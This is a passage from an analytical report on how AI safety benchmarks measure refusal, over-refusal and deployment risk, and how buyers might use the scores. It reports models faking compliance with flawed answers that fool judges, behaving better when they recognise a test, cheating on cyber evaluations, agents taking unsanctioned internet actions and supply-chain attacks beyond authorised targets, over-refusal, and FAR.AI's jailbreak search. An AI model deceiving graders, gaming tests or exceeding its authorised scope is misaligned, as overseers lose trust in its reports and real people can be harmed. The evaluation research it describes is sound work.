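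Developers can fill the gap by running the public prompts themselves. The *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026) gives the equivalent of a risk score of 33.0 and an over-refusal score of 3.6 for Palmyra x6 with the system message its developer adds automatically. Without the message, the risk score was 41.6. The report calls this performance exceptionally good, but the older Claude 4 Opus scored lower on both measures. The comparison is rough because the developer used a single, newer judge.

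FORTRESS probably understates over-refusal for specialists. Its harmless prompts are requests for things such as historical or educational information, which models are much less likely to refuse than a working biologist's question about a protein. Knight and colleagues also point out that an attacker can choose among models. When they scored the most harmful response to each prompt across all 26 models, the risk score was 89.0, so a refusal by one model may prevent little harm if another model will answer.

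### How the mix of prompts can decide the winner

A publisher who wants a single figure can merge the two rates by counting the share of all prompts that a model handles correctly. If a share *m* of the prompts is harmful, the model refuses a share *R* of those and it answers a share *C* of the harmless ones, the merged score is

*S* = *mR* + (1 − *m*)*C*.

Suppose Model A refuses 98% of harmful requests and answers 80% of harmless ones, while Model B refuses 90% and answers 97%.

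| Share of prompts that are harmful | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.962 | 0.907 |
| 68% | 0.922 | 0.922 |
| 10% | 0.818 | 0.963 |

Model A scores 8 points higher than Model B on harmful prompts and 17 points lower on harmless ones. If *m* is the share of prompts that are harmful, their merged scores are equal when 0.08*m* = 0.17(1 − *m*), which gives *m* = 0.68. Model A scores higher only when the share is above that. In many benchmarks, the share reflects little more than how many prompts of each kind the designers wrote. In XSTest, 44% of the prompts are unsafe, so Model B would have the higher merged score, 0.94 to 0.88.

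Ranking models by Youden's *J* still involves choosing a ratio of harmful to harmless prompts, because it gives the same ranking as a merged score with equal numbers of each. On the biology prompts, Grok 4.20 scores higher than Claude Opus 4.6 at that ratio, but Opus 4.6 would score higher if more than about 62% of the prompts were dual-use.

When the mix of harmful and harmless requests in a test matches real use, the merged score can rank a model that answers every harmful request above one that refuses them all. If 1% of a product's requests are harmful, a model that answers everything scores 0.99, and one that refuses every harmful request and 2% of the harmless ones scores 0.98. The merged score counts wrongly refusing a recipe request and correctly describing a weapon as equal errors, so each error also needs to be weighted by how serious it is.

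In Claude Opus 5's results, the claude.ai system prompt reduced harmful responses by 2.2 percentage points compared with the bare API, but raised over-refusals by 0.38 points. If 100 of 10,000 requests were harmful, we would expect about two fewer harmful answers and 38 more wrongful refusals. That trade could easily be worthwhile if the two harmful answers concerned suicide methods, but might not be if they concerned song lyrics. The change would lower a merged score in either case.

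### Responses that are not what they seem

Even when the two rates are kept separate, sorting responses into refusals and answers can misclassify them. *OR-Bench* calls refusal "a false binary", because a model can respond without either refusing or giving the harmful answer. For example, a model asked which cleaning products produce poisonous gas might say which ones not to mix, without helping the user produce the gas deliberately, and a refusal rate counts this as a failure.

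Other partial answers are less reassuring. Gemini 3.1 Pro and MiniMax M2.7 refused similar shares of the dual-use biology prompts, 17% and 14%. But MiniMax answered 65% in full, while Gemini answered 16% in full and 64% in part, leaving out some of the substance and adding caveats. Nine of the 18 frontier models in the study refused fewer than half of the dual-use prompts and partly answered at least a tenth. In this group, only about a third of the partial answers had a safety-related reason code. The others may be incomplete because the model lacked the knowledge, and the "partial" label doesn't show whether the missing part was the dangerous one.

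One remedy is to score what a response contains. In *ROK-FORTRESS*, a Korean and English extension of FORTRESS, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) score each response using yes-or-no questions, weighted from 1 to 3 by how dangerous the information would be. If a prompt had three questions with weights of 1, 1 and 3, a response that revealed only a generic method would score 20%, and one that revealed only the critical step would score 60%. A safe refusal scores zero. They also removed questions that penalised a response for lacking a disclaimer, since a disclaimer doesn't make instructions less useful to an attacker.

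Judging a model's answers for harmful content works only if the judge can tell whether the content is real. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (Panfilov et al., 2025) found that some models fake compliance. In one example, a model appeared to explain how to synthesise Neuroxin-9 and Cyanide-12, two chemicals that do not exist.

The researchers gave more than 80 models harmful requests and three options: refuse, comply, or pretend to comply by giving a flawed answer. Many models preferred pretending to refusing, though GPT-5 and Kimi K2 almost never pretended. The tendency varied unpredictably within model families and had no clear relation to general capability. In a second experiment, the researchers told models to write convincing fake answers and tested them on eight established judges, including those from HarmBench and StrongREJECT. The fake answers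 fooled the judges, and more capable models wrote more convincing ones.

Suppose one model gives real help with 2% of harmful requests and fake answers to another 30%, while a second gives real help with 10% and refuses the rest. A judge that counts the fake answers as real help will report attack success rates of 32% for the first model and 10% for the second, so the safer model will look about three times as dangerous.

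The study's rates don't show how often models fake compliance in ordinary use, because the researchers offered faking as an option and gave examples of it. Models do seem to fake compliance without such prompting, though. Panfilov and colleagues cite red-teaming reports from OpenAI and Anthropic in which models seemed to comply with a jailbreak but gave a safe response, causing errors in automated grading. Fake answers may also cause harm. A flawed recipe for an explosive could still injure someone, and a legitimate researcher who receives false information may never find out, whereas a refusal is obvious.

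Panfilov and colleagues could detect the faking with probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. To check the probes, they told models to give wrong answers to mathematics problems, where anyone can verify the answer. The probes reliably separated deliberately wrong answers from correct ones in the larger models. The method requires access to a model's internals, so a customer who reaches the model only through an API can't use it.

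An agent's words can contradict its actions. For example, it might send a payment and then write that it can't help with payments. A judge that reads only the final message would record a refusal, but a program that checks the account would record a successful attack.

A weak model can look safe because it tries to help an attacker and fails, as some did on AgentHarm. FORTRESS's second score doesn't fully solve this, because it counts refusals of harmless prompts but ignores the quality of the answers. A model that answered every prompt with confident nonsense could score close to zero on both measures, which Scale describes as the ideal result. An evaluator could detect such a model by also grading the usefulness of its answers to harmless prompts. As *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* argues, a benchmark that records only whether a model refused or answered can't distinguish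 a safe model from one that is over-cautious, incapable or confused about the instruction.

### Refusal rates as a regression test

Refusal rates are easier to defend for comparing versions of one model. A developer can send a new version the old prompts, with the same settings and judge, much as software developers run regression tests to check that an update hasn't broken something that used to work. Many of the errors in the prompts and the judging will then affect both versions about equally. The test is also cheap enough to run after every update.

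Weidener and colleagues compared three versions of Claude Opus in this way. Between versions 4.5 and 4.6, only six of 703 matched trials changed, three in each direction. Between 4.6 and 4.7, 112 trials changed from an answer to a refusal and one changed back. The trials aren't independent, because each prompt had five, but counting by prompt also shows a shift toward refusal. The usual outcome changed from an answer to a refusal for 23 prompts and from a refusal to an answer for none. If the two versions were equally strict, the chance of all 23 changes going in the same direction would be about one in four million.

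The test detected a real change, but the rise in the overall refusal rate from 75.0% to 90.9% would, on its own, have made it look like an improvement. Of the 23 prompts, 21 were harmless and two were borderline. Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use prompt, so version 4.7 couldn't refuse more of them. A regression test made up only of dual-use and plainly harmful requests would have found no difference, with a refusal rate of 100% before and after. The test set also needs harmless prompts, and some harmful ones that the current version doesn't always refuse.

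A falling refusal rate can be just as misleading, because training a model to give safe partial answers where it used to refuse lowers the rate without increasing harm. An unexpected change in either direction is a reason to read the responses that changed, which for Opus 4.7 would have meant reading the responses to 23 prompts.

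## Do test scores predict behaviour in deployment?

A regression test can show that a new model responds differently to a fixed set of prompts, but a buyer wants to know whether a model that does better on the test will also do less harm in use. The answer depends on the test's predictive validity, the degree to which its scores forecast later behaviour outside the test. Universities can check the predictive validity of an entrance exam by comparing applicants' marks with their later grades.

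To check whether a score predicts a language model's behaviour in deployment, an evaluator would record the score and define a failure before release, then count failures in real use. The score should also predict the failure rate better than a simple forecast that repeats the previous model's rate. That forecast will be fairly accurate if each model behaves much like the one before it.

Very little evidence of this kind exists, partly because only developers can see enough real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) seems to be the only public study that follows this design across many kinds of harm. HELM Safety, AILuminate and the commercial indices appear to have no equivalent.

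### A forecast checked against ChatGPT traffic

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI mainly wanted to test a method they call deployment simulation. They take real ChatGPT conversations with an existing model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have an unreleased model write the next response. A GPT-5 grader labels the responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from harassment to deceiving the user about tool use. The share it flags is the forecast for the new model's behaviour in deployment. After release, the same grader labels a sample of the new model's real responses to check the forecast. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series models.

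The researchers also checked a conventional test, which is more relevant to published safety scores. OpenAI's system cards report results on "Challenging Prompts", a set of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. The table compares changes on that test with changes in deployment behaviour for five of the 27 cases the paper lists.

| Category and models | Unsafe responses on the test | Flagged in use, per 100,000 responses |
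|---|---|---|
| Hate, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 15.9% to 2.1% | 38.0 to 17.8 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 7.7% to 0.0% | 13.2 to 11.4 |
| Violence, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 14.5% to 9.1% | 11.3 to 11.4 |
| Violent wrongdoing, GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 1.8% to 4.1% | 35.2 to 19.7 |
| Extremism, GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 0.0% to 0.0% | 0.1 to 2.0 |

On non-violent wrongdoing, the test results suggested that OpenAI had eliminated the problem, but the rate in deployment fell by only about 14%. Across all 27 cases, the test correctly predicted the direction of change 16 times, which is not much better than chance.

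In the 13 cases where the rate in use changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the test was right 7 times and the simulation 12 times. This comparison is slightly unfair to the test, because three of its six misses concerned extremism, where every model scored zero and the researchers counted a tie as wrong. Without those cases, the test was right in 7 of 10 and the simulation in 9 of 10. Still, a test that no model fails can't predict a rise in the rate in use.

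The simulation also forecasts the rates themselves. Over 60 combinations of category and model, the forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the real rates on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easier to achieve here because some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others and tend to stay that way. For the 27 listed cases, the simulated rates have a correlation of about 0.89 with the outcomes, compared with about 0.83 when the previous model's rates are used as the forecast.

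In the formal test on GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer than this simpler forecast in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. A forecast is most useful when a rate is about to change, but nobody knows beforehand which categories will change.

The researchers registered their first GPT-5.4 forecasts before the model's release. After the release, but before looking at the outcomes, they replaced these forecasts because they had made the simulation more realistic. Only the first set was therefore fully fixed before release, and it didn't significantly beat either the previous rates (p = 0.64) or the conventional test (p = 0.13). The revised set beat the conventional test (p = 0.006), but correcting an error in the comparison weakened this to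 p = 0.047, and the paper says the corrected result should not count as confirmatory.

The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

The outcome measure is also a problem, because the same grader produced both the forecasts and the "real" rates. If it makes the same mistakes before and after release, the two figures will agree even if both are wrong. The grader flagged GPT-5.4 for self-harm content 3.7 times per 100,000 responses, so a false positive rate of just 0.003% could account for most of those flags. OpenAI had validated its graders for earlier system cards, but the study still forecasts flags rather than the number of people harmed.

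The results may also not carry over to other products. The main study left out API and enterprise traffic, conversations with file attachments, and users who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their data for improving models.

### What separates a test from use

Test prompts may differ from what users send, and an attacker can spread an attack over several messages. An agent may take hundreds of steps with tools and permissions that the test didn't include. The product may have filters that the tested model lacked, in which case the test probably overstates the risk. Conversely, the test may have included filters that some customers don't get.

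Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment, which let them separate two of these differences, the mix of conversations and how the model was run. If only the mix of conversations had differed, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The rest of the 21-fold error on calculator hacking came from how they ran the model, and they suspect the main cause was using different sampling software from the live service. A test can therefore be badly wrong even when its prompts are realistic.

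Forecasts based on older conversations are less accurate but still have some use. Those based on WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They picked the better-behaved of two models 63.9% of the time. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) presents public data as a way for outsiders to evaluate models under realistic conditions. The method may work less well for other developers' models because the conversations came from ChatGPT.

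Agents are harder to simulate because their behaviour depends on files and online services that change. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the evaluator wants to forecast. For about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, the researchers instead had another language model supply the results of tool calls. A GPT-5.4-based detector, asked to pick the real session from a pair, chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to chance, when the simulating model could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool results and read-only network services. GPT-5.4's simulated misbehaviour rates were also similar to its real ones. This comparison checks the simulation but does not yet forecast a new model's behaviour.

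Few ordinary conversations involve determined attackers, so even a perfect simulation of those conversations would be a poor guide to what happens when a determined attacker targets the model. Williams and colleagues recommend keeping conventional stress tests for such cases.

### Models that recognise a test

A language model that recognises it is being tested may behave more carefully than usual. Williams and colleagues measured this recognition, called evaluation awareness, in three ways for GPT-5.2. The second and third rows of the table cover only alignment tests, which check for behaviour such as scheming and reward hacking.

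| Measure | Conventional tests | Real ChatGPT traffic |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model, when asked, classifies the session as a test | 98.9% to 100% | 5.38% |
| The model's reasoning states that it is in a test | 1.20% to 26.80% | 0.018% |
| The model reasons about how its work will be overseen | 61.87% to 76.03% | 0.12% |

All three rates for simulated deployments were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real traffic.

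The first row shows that these tests are easy to recognise as tests, mostly from obvious cues such as exam-style questions. It doesn't show that the model was thinking about being tested while it worked. A request for a phishing email with no context may be just as recognisable, but the study didn't include refusal benchmarks, so that would need to be measured separately.

OpenAI states that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, citing work on Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 and its own o3. The size of the effect is much less clear. Williams and colleagues found that awareness more often seemed to affect the model's decisions in alignment tests than in simulated deployments, but they didn't estimate how much this changed the misbehaviour rates.

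Suppose a model's output identifies 26.8% of test sessions as tests, and the model behaves well in all of those but misbehaves in 5% of other sessions, including those in deployment. The measured misbehaviour rate will be about 3.7%, roughly a quarter below the deployment rate, which would be tolerable for many purposes. But if the model detects 99% of test sessions without mentioning it in its output, and behaves well in all of them, the measured rate will be 0.05%, a hundredth of the deployment rate.

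Tests could also make a model look less safe than it is in deployment. A model that treats a scenario as fiction might take actions that it would avoid if it treated the risk to people as real.

### What a test with no failures can rule out

Suppose a model passes 500 trials without a single failure. If its true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)^500. Setting that equal to 5% gives the largest rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

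*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/500) ≈ 0.6%.

A product with a 0.6% failure rate would fail about 6,000 times in a million uses. If *n* trials produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/*n*, so ruling out more than one failure per million uses would take about three million trials without a failure.

The limit applies to deployment only if the test prompts resemble the requests users make there. If all 500 prompts were plainly worded harmful requests, it doesn't apply to disguised ones. The limit can also overstate the risk in ordinary use. If 1% of a product's requests are harmful and resemble those in the test, the limit is 60 harmful answers per million requests.

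The same problem affects searches for new kinds of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues sampled about 700,000 of GPT-5.4's real responses and found no new kinds. If there were at most ten new kinds, and the audit would notice any that appeared at least ten times, this result rules out, at 95% confidence, only kinds that occur more than about 29 times per million responses. The researchers point out that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not show up in a simulation of one million. The chance of it appearing at all would be about 10%.

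One remedy is to test risky conversations more heavily and correct for this afterwards. If an evaluator knew that 1% of conversations carried nearly all the risk, 500 trials drawn from those, with no failures, would lower the upper limit on the overall failure rate from 6,000 per million to about 60. But the evaluator has to know which conversations are risky, and would miss any failure in the other 99%.

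Another approach is to estimate how close a model came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), a study led by Anthropic researchers, uses each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds to it with the unwanted behaviour. That probability can be above zero even if the behaviour never appeared in the test. The study then forecasts how the risk grows as a deployed model receives more prompts.

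Angell, Singhal and colleagues set out a version of the calculation in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026). If *F*(τ) is the share of prompts whose probability of a harmful response is no higher than τ, the chance that at least one of *n* prompts exceeds τ is

1 − *F*(τ)^*n*.

Suppose one prompt in 10,000 has more than a 1% chance of producing a harmful response. A test with 500 prompts has a 95% chance of containing no such prompt, but a product that receives 100,000 prompts will almost certainly receive at least one. The evaluator can estimate *F* from the test prompts using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large values.

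In one experiment, Angell and colleagues wrote 25 paraphrases of each of 309 queries, giving 7,725 prompts, and used 30% of them to forecast the risk on the other 70%. This is evidence that the extrapolation can work, but the "deployment" prompts came from the same collection as the test prompts and were only about 2.3 times as numerous, so it doesn't show that a test written by researchers can forecast what real users will encounter. Jones and colleagues suggest building the test from previous usage, or running a small beta test, in the hope that past prompts represent future ones.

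### Harm that nobody asked for

Refusal tests use harmful requests, but models can also behave harmfully without one. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, observed this in agents it had given a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), it ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations.

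| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project, and a human maintainer rejected it. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. A model that refuses every harmful request on a benchmark could still do this, because the agent's assigned task was legitimate.

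AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which block dangerous activity in the public versions. The results therefore apply to models under those conditions, not to the products companies can buy.

Even for these models, the table is a poor basis for estimating incident rates. The runs weren't independent, since one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, and most of the actions belonged to a single sustained line of activity. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the rules, although agents also went out of bounds in some runs with the correct instructions. AISI is also unsure whether the agents knew they were dealing with real people. The clean results for the other five models are weak evidence too, because those models averaged only about nine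 runs each, and nine runs without an incident are compatible with a true rate as high as 28%.

OpenAI adds that the prompt identified the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope. AISI says it hadn't specifically told the agents to avoid social engineering, because such instructions hadn't seemed necessary before. Breaking the rules of a test is apparently common. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that AISI found every model it tested tried to cheat on its cyber evaluations at least sometimes, with GPT-5.6 Sol doing so in 12.6% of tests.

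In September, AISI reported that in simulated tests with no real targets, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks on software that other people's systems depend on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. These results don't show how often a deployed product would do the same.

OpenAI's own tests suggest the opposite. After its agents broke into the model-hosting site Hugging Face during an evaluation in July, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised targets. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none. The models were tested without production safeguards, so these figures also describe models and not products. OpenAI also reports that Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions, such as unauthorised transactions, in realistic browsing and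 workplace settings. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticises the launch announcement for omitting independent findings, described in OpenAI's system card, that Astra attempted simulated supply-chain attacks and created fake identities.

Both sets of results could be correct. Astra might behave better on most work and worse in the situation AISI simulated. Or OpenAI may have trained Astra on situations like those in its own test, which would improve that score more than behaviour elsewhere. A company that wants an agent to contribute to public software can't tell from the 0% alone which explanation is right.

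### From a score to an expected loss

Even an accurate failure rate doesn't measure how much damage each failure does. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79% relied mainly on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled justification for them. About 68% tested single messages in isolation. One author classified the benchmarks and another checked the results, and Yu and colleagues advise treating the counts as indicative.

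The review, which first appeared in January 2026, proposes borrowing from safety engineering, where risk is likelihood multiplied by severity. The first step is to multiply the share of harmful requests that a model doesn't refuse by how common such requests are. Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 model, refused 80.6% of a benchmark's sexual requests and 84.8% of its requests about violence and extremism. In WildChat, 5.93% of queries were sexual and 0.79% concerned violence or extremism. The products are 1.15% and 0.12% of all queries, so two similar refusal rates imply a tenfold difference in exposure. (The paper's main table swaps the refusal rates and the results for these two categories, but its appendix has them right.)

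This estimate assumes that real requests are as harmful as the test prompts and that the model refuses them equally often. As a rough comparison, OpenAI's grader flagged GPT-5.4 for sexual content in 110.2 of every 100,000 real responses, a tenth of the estimate for Haiku. This doesn't refute the estimate, because the models, users and definitions all differ. Sexual content was again much more common than violence, which the grader flagged in 13.7 of every 100,000 responses.

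Yu and colleagues then estimate what copyright failures might cost a platform in a year. They multiply five factors:

- a failure rate of 0.6%, from GPT-4 Turbo's results on copyright requests under jailbreaks written by people
- a 1% share of relevant queries, from the frequency of known jailbreak patterns in WildChat
- a 0.2% chance of legal action, from the ratio of US copyright lawsuits to takedown notices
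- 3.65 million queries a year, for a platform with 1,000 daily users
- $31,591 per case, from 202 awards of statutory damages.

The product is about $13,800, and the researchers round it to the nearest power of ten, $10,000. They stress that this is an illustration, not a prediction. The table shows what happens when one factor changes.

| Change | Estimated annual cost |
|---|---|
| None | $13,800 |
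| The model's failure rate doubles | $28,000 |
| Only 5% of jailbreak attempts concern copyright | $700 |
| The mean award replaces the typical one | About $180,000 |

The 1% is the frequency of all jailbreak attempts, so using it assumes that every attempt concerns copyright. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that the figure leaves out users who ask for protected text without a jailbreak. Including them would raise the cost. The $31,591 is an average on a logarithmic scale, which gives a typical award. An expected cost requires the ordinary mean, which is far higher because of a few very large awards. If awards follow the lognormal distribution that the paper's cut-offs suggest, the mean is about $400,000.

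The chance of legal action is perhaps the least reliable figure, because takedown notices generally concern material that copyright holders have found online, and few of them will see what a chatbot wrote in a private conversation.

Doubling the benchmark's failure rate changes the estimate much less than either of the other two corrections does, so a more precise benchmark would improve the estimate only slightly. But when one company compares two models for the same product, most of the uncertain factors are the same for both and cancel out. A model with half the failure rate then has half the expected cost, provided that the rates hold for that company's users and the two models' failures are equally serious.

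The factors don't cancel in comparisons between whole platforms. In another illustration, Yu and colleagues estimate the potential harm from poor responses to American teenagers about suicide attempts, and their figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is about 14 times that for Claude Sonnet 5. Both models fell below the standard for a good response 12.5% of the time. The estimates differ because the researchers assumed that about 20 times as many of these conversations take place with Sol. A public health agency might reasonably start with the more popular service, but the 14-fold difference wouldn't help a school work out which model would respond better to its pupils.

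## Can a single number support a purchasing decision?

A school can't run an evaluation like OpenAI's or AISI's because it has no archive of conversations to replay and nobody to grade thousands of responses. Without a published safety score, it would probably choose a model by price or reputation. An imperfect score is therefore still worth using if it is a better guide than those.

### The case for one number

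Many larger organisations are in the same position as the school. In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) describe public agencies that have to compare models although no safety benchmark exists for their language or sector, and building one may cost too much. Where benchmarks do exist, users can't tell how reliable one is without spending considerable time and resources on it, according to *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*. With a common figure, one competent organisation does the testing and every buyer can use the result.

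A shared score also lets buyers compare suppliers. FAR.AI complains in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that developers describe their safeguards in their own terms, usually by comparing a model with its predecessor. Buyers can learn from this that a model has improved, but not whether it is as secure as a rival.

Supporters also expect public rankings to push developers to improve. FAR.AI hopes to make security "a race worth winning", and it argues that the lowest-ranked developer has a clear way to improve because defences already exist against every weakness it found. This is plausible, but there isn't yet much evidence that safety rankings have led developers to improve. Rankings also reward only what they measure. FAR.AI's leaderboard doesn't penalise over-refusal, so a developer could climb it by making its model refuse more requests of every kind.

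### The case against

Gautam and colleagues object that a score is specific to a particular test and isn't a property of the model. They treat the scenarios, grading rules, judge, settings and number of repetitions as one measuring instrument, so changing any of them creates a new one. A score can support the claim that one model did better than another on that instrument, but not the claim that either model is safe or complies with the law. They want evaluators to publish average scores, rates of severe failure, uncertainty and the identity of the judge together, without combining them into a ranking.

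Another objection is that a single score doesn't show what the benchmark covers. General-purpose models have so many uses that no set of prompts can cover them all, so a benchmark's designers have to say which ones it does cover. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* reviewed 26 benchmarks and found that the designers of 16 had done nothing to reduce the risk of defining the task too broadly for the benchmark to cover. A buyer who sees only a safety score of 92 will probably assume that it covers whatever use they have in mind.

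According to the business magazine Raconteur, some people object more broadly that test results can't justify calling a model either safe or unsafe, because safety institutes in different countries use different tests. This seems only half right, because disagreement about methods is a good reason to doubt that a model is safe, but it doesn't undo a tester's finding that the model will explain how to make a nerve agent.

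An overall score used as an index doesn't have to measure one property, but it does need weights, and different buyers may need very different ones.

### Two buyers and two models

A buyer can estimate the cost of a model's mistakes from five quantities:

expected cost per task = *q*·*s*·*L* + (1 − *q*)·*r*·*c*.

Here *q* is the share of tasks in which someone attacks the model, *s* is the attack success rate, *L* is the loss from a successful attack, *r* is the over-refusal rate, and *c* is the cost of refusing a harmless task.

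Suppose attacks on Model A succeed 2% of the time, and it refuses 12% of harmless tasks. For Model B, the rates are 8% and 2%. One buyer runs a chat service that attracts few attacks and would lose little if one succeeded. The other wants an agent that makes payments.

| Per 10,000 tasks | Chat service | Payments agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks attacked | 10 | 100 |
| Loss from each successful attack | 10 | 5,000 |
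| Cost of each wrongful refusal | 1 | 1 |
| **Total cost with Model A** | 2 + 1,199 = 1,201 | 10,000 + 1,188 = 11,188 |
| **Total cost with Model B** | 8 + 200 = 208 | 40,000 + 198 = 40,198 |

Model B is the better choice for the chat service, and Model A for the payments agent. No single published score can rank the models correctly for both buyers, because any formula that combines the two rates into one score ranks the models the same way for everyone. If the publisher ranks by attack success rate alone, the chat service will choose Model A and pay about 1,000 more than it needs to. If the publisher ranks by over-refusal, the payments company will choose Model B and lose about 29,000.

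Buyers often need only rough estimates of *q* and *L*. With the other figures unchanged, Model A is better for the payments agent if there are more than about 3 attacks per 10,000 tasks, and better for the chat service only if attacks make up more than 14% of tasks. Each buyer could misjudge the attack rate by a factor of ten and still choose correctly.

The buyer's controls can matter more than these estimates. Suppose the payments company has a person approve large transfers, which reduces the average loss per successful attack from 5,000 to 50. Excluding the cost of the approvals, which should be similar for both models, Model A would then cost 1,288 and Model B 598, so Model B would be the better choice. A company should therefore decide on its controls before it chooses a model.

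The formula gives each model a single number, but its weights come from the buyer's own use of the model, so the number can support only that buyer's choice. The formula also needs the right inputs. For example, if attackers typically try 15 times, *s* has to be the success rate within 15 attempts.

### What each decision needs

Choosing between two models is only one of the decisions that a buyer makes.

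| Decision | What the buyer needs to know | How far one published figure helps |
|---|---|---|
| Excluding a supplier | Whether the model has a serious weakness | It can be enough, if a bad result is reliable |
| Shortlisting | Which models might suit this use | It helps if the buyer sets a generous cut-off |
| Choosing between finalists | How much they differ in the buyer's own setting | Very little |
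| Approving a use | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable | Very little |
| Noticing deterioration | Whether the product has changed | It helps only if someone repeats the same test |

### A floor for excluding suppliers

A fairly crude measure can justify excluding a supplier if a bad result reliably indicates a serious weakness. FAR.AI designed its Minimal Standard for Safeguards as a minimum of this kind. A model fails if an attacker can readily find a jailbreak that reliably makes it help with cyber attacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. According to *AI Security Leaderboard*, a model that meets the standard may still be insecure, but failing it guarantees that the safeguards aren't state of the art, because other developers already use defences that stop the same attacks.

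FAR.AI tested models against the standard with the 1,500 random and expert-guided attacks behind its leaderboard. It first tried every attack on each model with eight harmful requests from each of five areas. An attack that worked on at least four of the eight moved on to 24 new requests in that area, and one that worked on at least half of those moved on to the full set of 72. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least three-quarters of the full set, or 54 requests. The early rounds save money and should miss few strong attacks, since an attack that works 75% of the time has about a 97% chance of passing the first round.

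In July 2026, a universal jailbreak cost an estimated $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. None was found for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, for which the estimate was more than $14,200. These estimates assume the attacker has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what a real attacker would spend.

Errors by the automated judges couldn't plausibly account for the 54 apparent successes out of 72. People checked 600 responses and found that the judges had wrongly flagged only 2.3% of those that weren't real jailbreaks, and 7.6% in the worst area, chemical weapons.

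A pass is much weaker evidence, partly because the judges missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks, and 33% of those in biology. If they missed a third of every biology attack's successes, an attack that always worked would appear to work 67% of the time and wouldn't count as universal. The misses can't be spread that evenly, because FAR.AI did find ten universal jailbreaks for biology on the older Grok 4.3, but it may have failed to count others. An attack that really works on 70% of requests about nerve agents doesn't count either, although an attacker would probably still find it useful.

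The search also covered only a tiny part of the possible attacks. If none of 1,000 random attacks is a universal jailbreak, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of all such attacks are. But FAR.AI's techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so there could still be about 300,000 universal jailbreaks among them.

FAR.AI also left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, though these attacks can be especially effective against well-defended models. It tested the models only in chat, so a pass doesn't show whether an agent would follow instructions planted in an email. It didn't check whether the harmful answers were accurate.

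A model's safeguards against weapons misuse may matter even to a company that wants an assistant to summarise invoices. FAR.AI argues that developers have put the most effort into protecting against biological weapons and cyber attacks, so a model that is weak there is probably weak elsewhere too. This is reasonable but unproven, and a model that resists jailbreaks may not resist prompt injection. Public buyers have a further reason to care, because an attacker refused by one model can turn to another. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require models to meet its floor for public contracts.

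Any such requirement would have to apply to specific model versions. With expert guidance, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.5, but in each of the other four areas it found about as many as on Grok 4.3, or more. Google has released its Gemini 4 models since the July tests. Excluding a supplier because of an old model could rule out a product that now passes.

### Shortlisting and choosing between finalists

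A shortlist only has to include the best model for the buyer, so small errors in a ranking do little harm if the cut-off is generous. Large errors can still exclude that model. In Cisco's tests, Nova 2 Lite did badly on single messages but had the best result in longer conversations, so a buyer who used only the single-message figure might have dropped it. In the example above, a strict limit on attack success would exclude Model B, which suits the chat service best. It is safer to use a few figures that match the intended use and drop only the models that are clearly worse.

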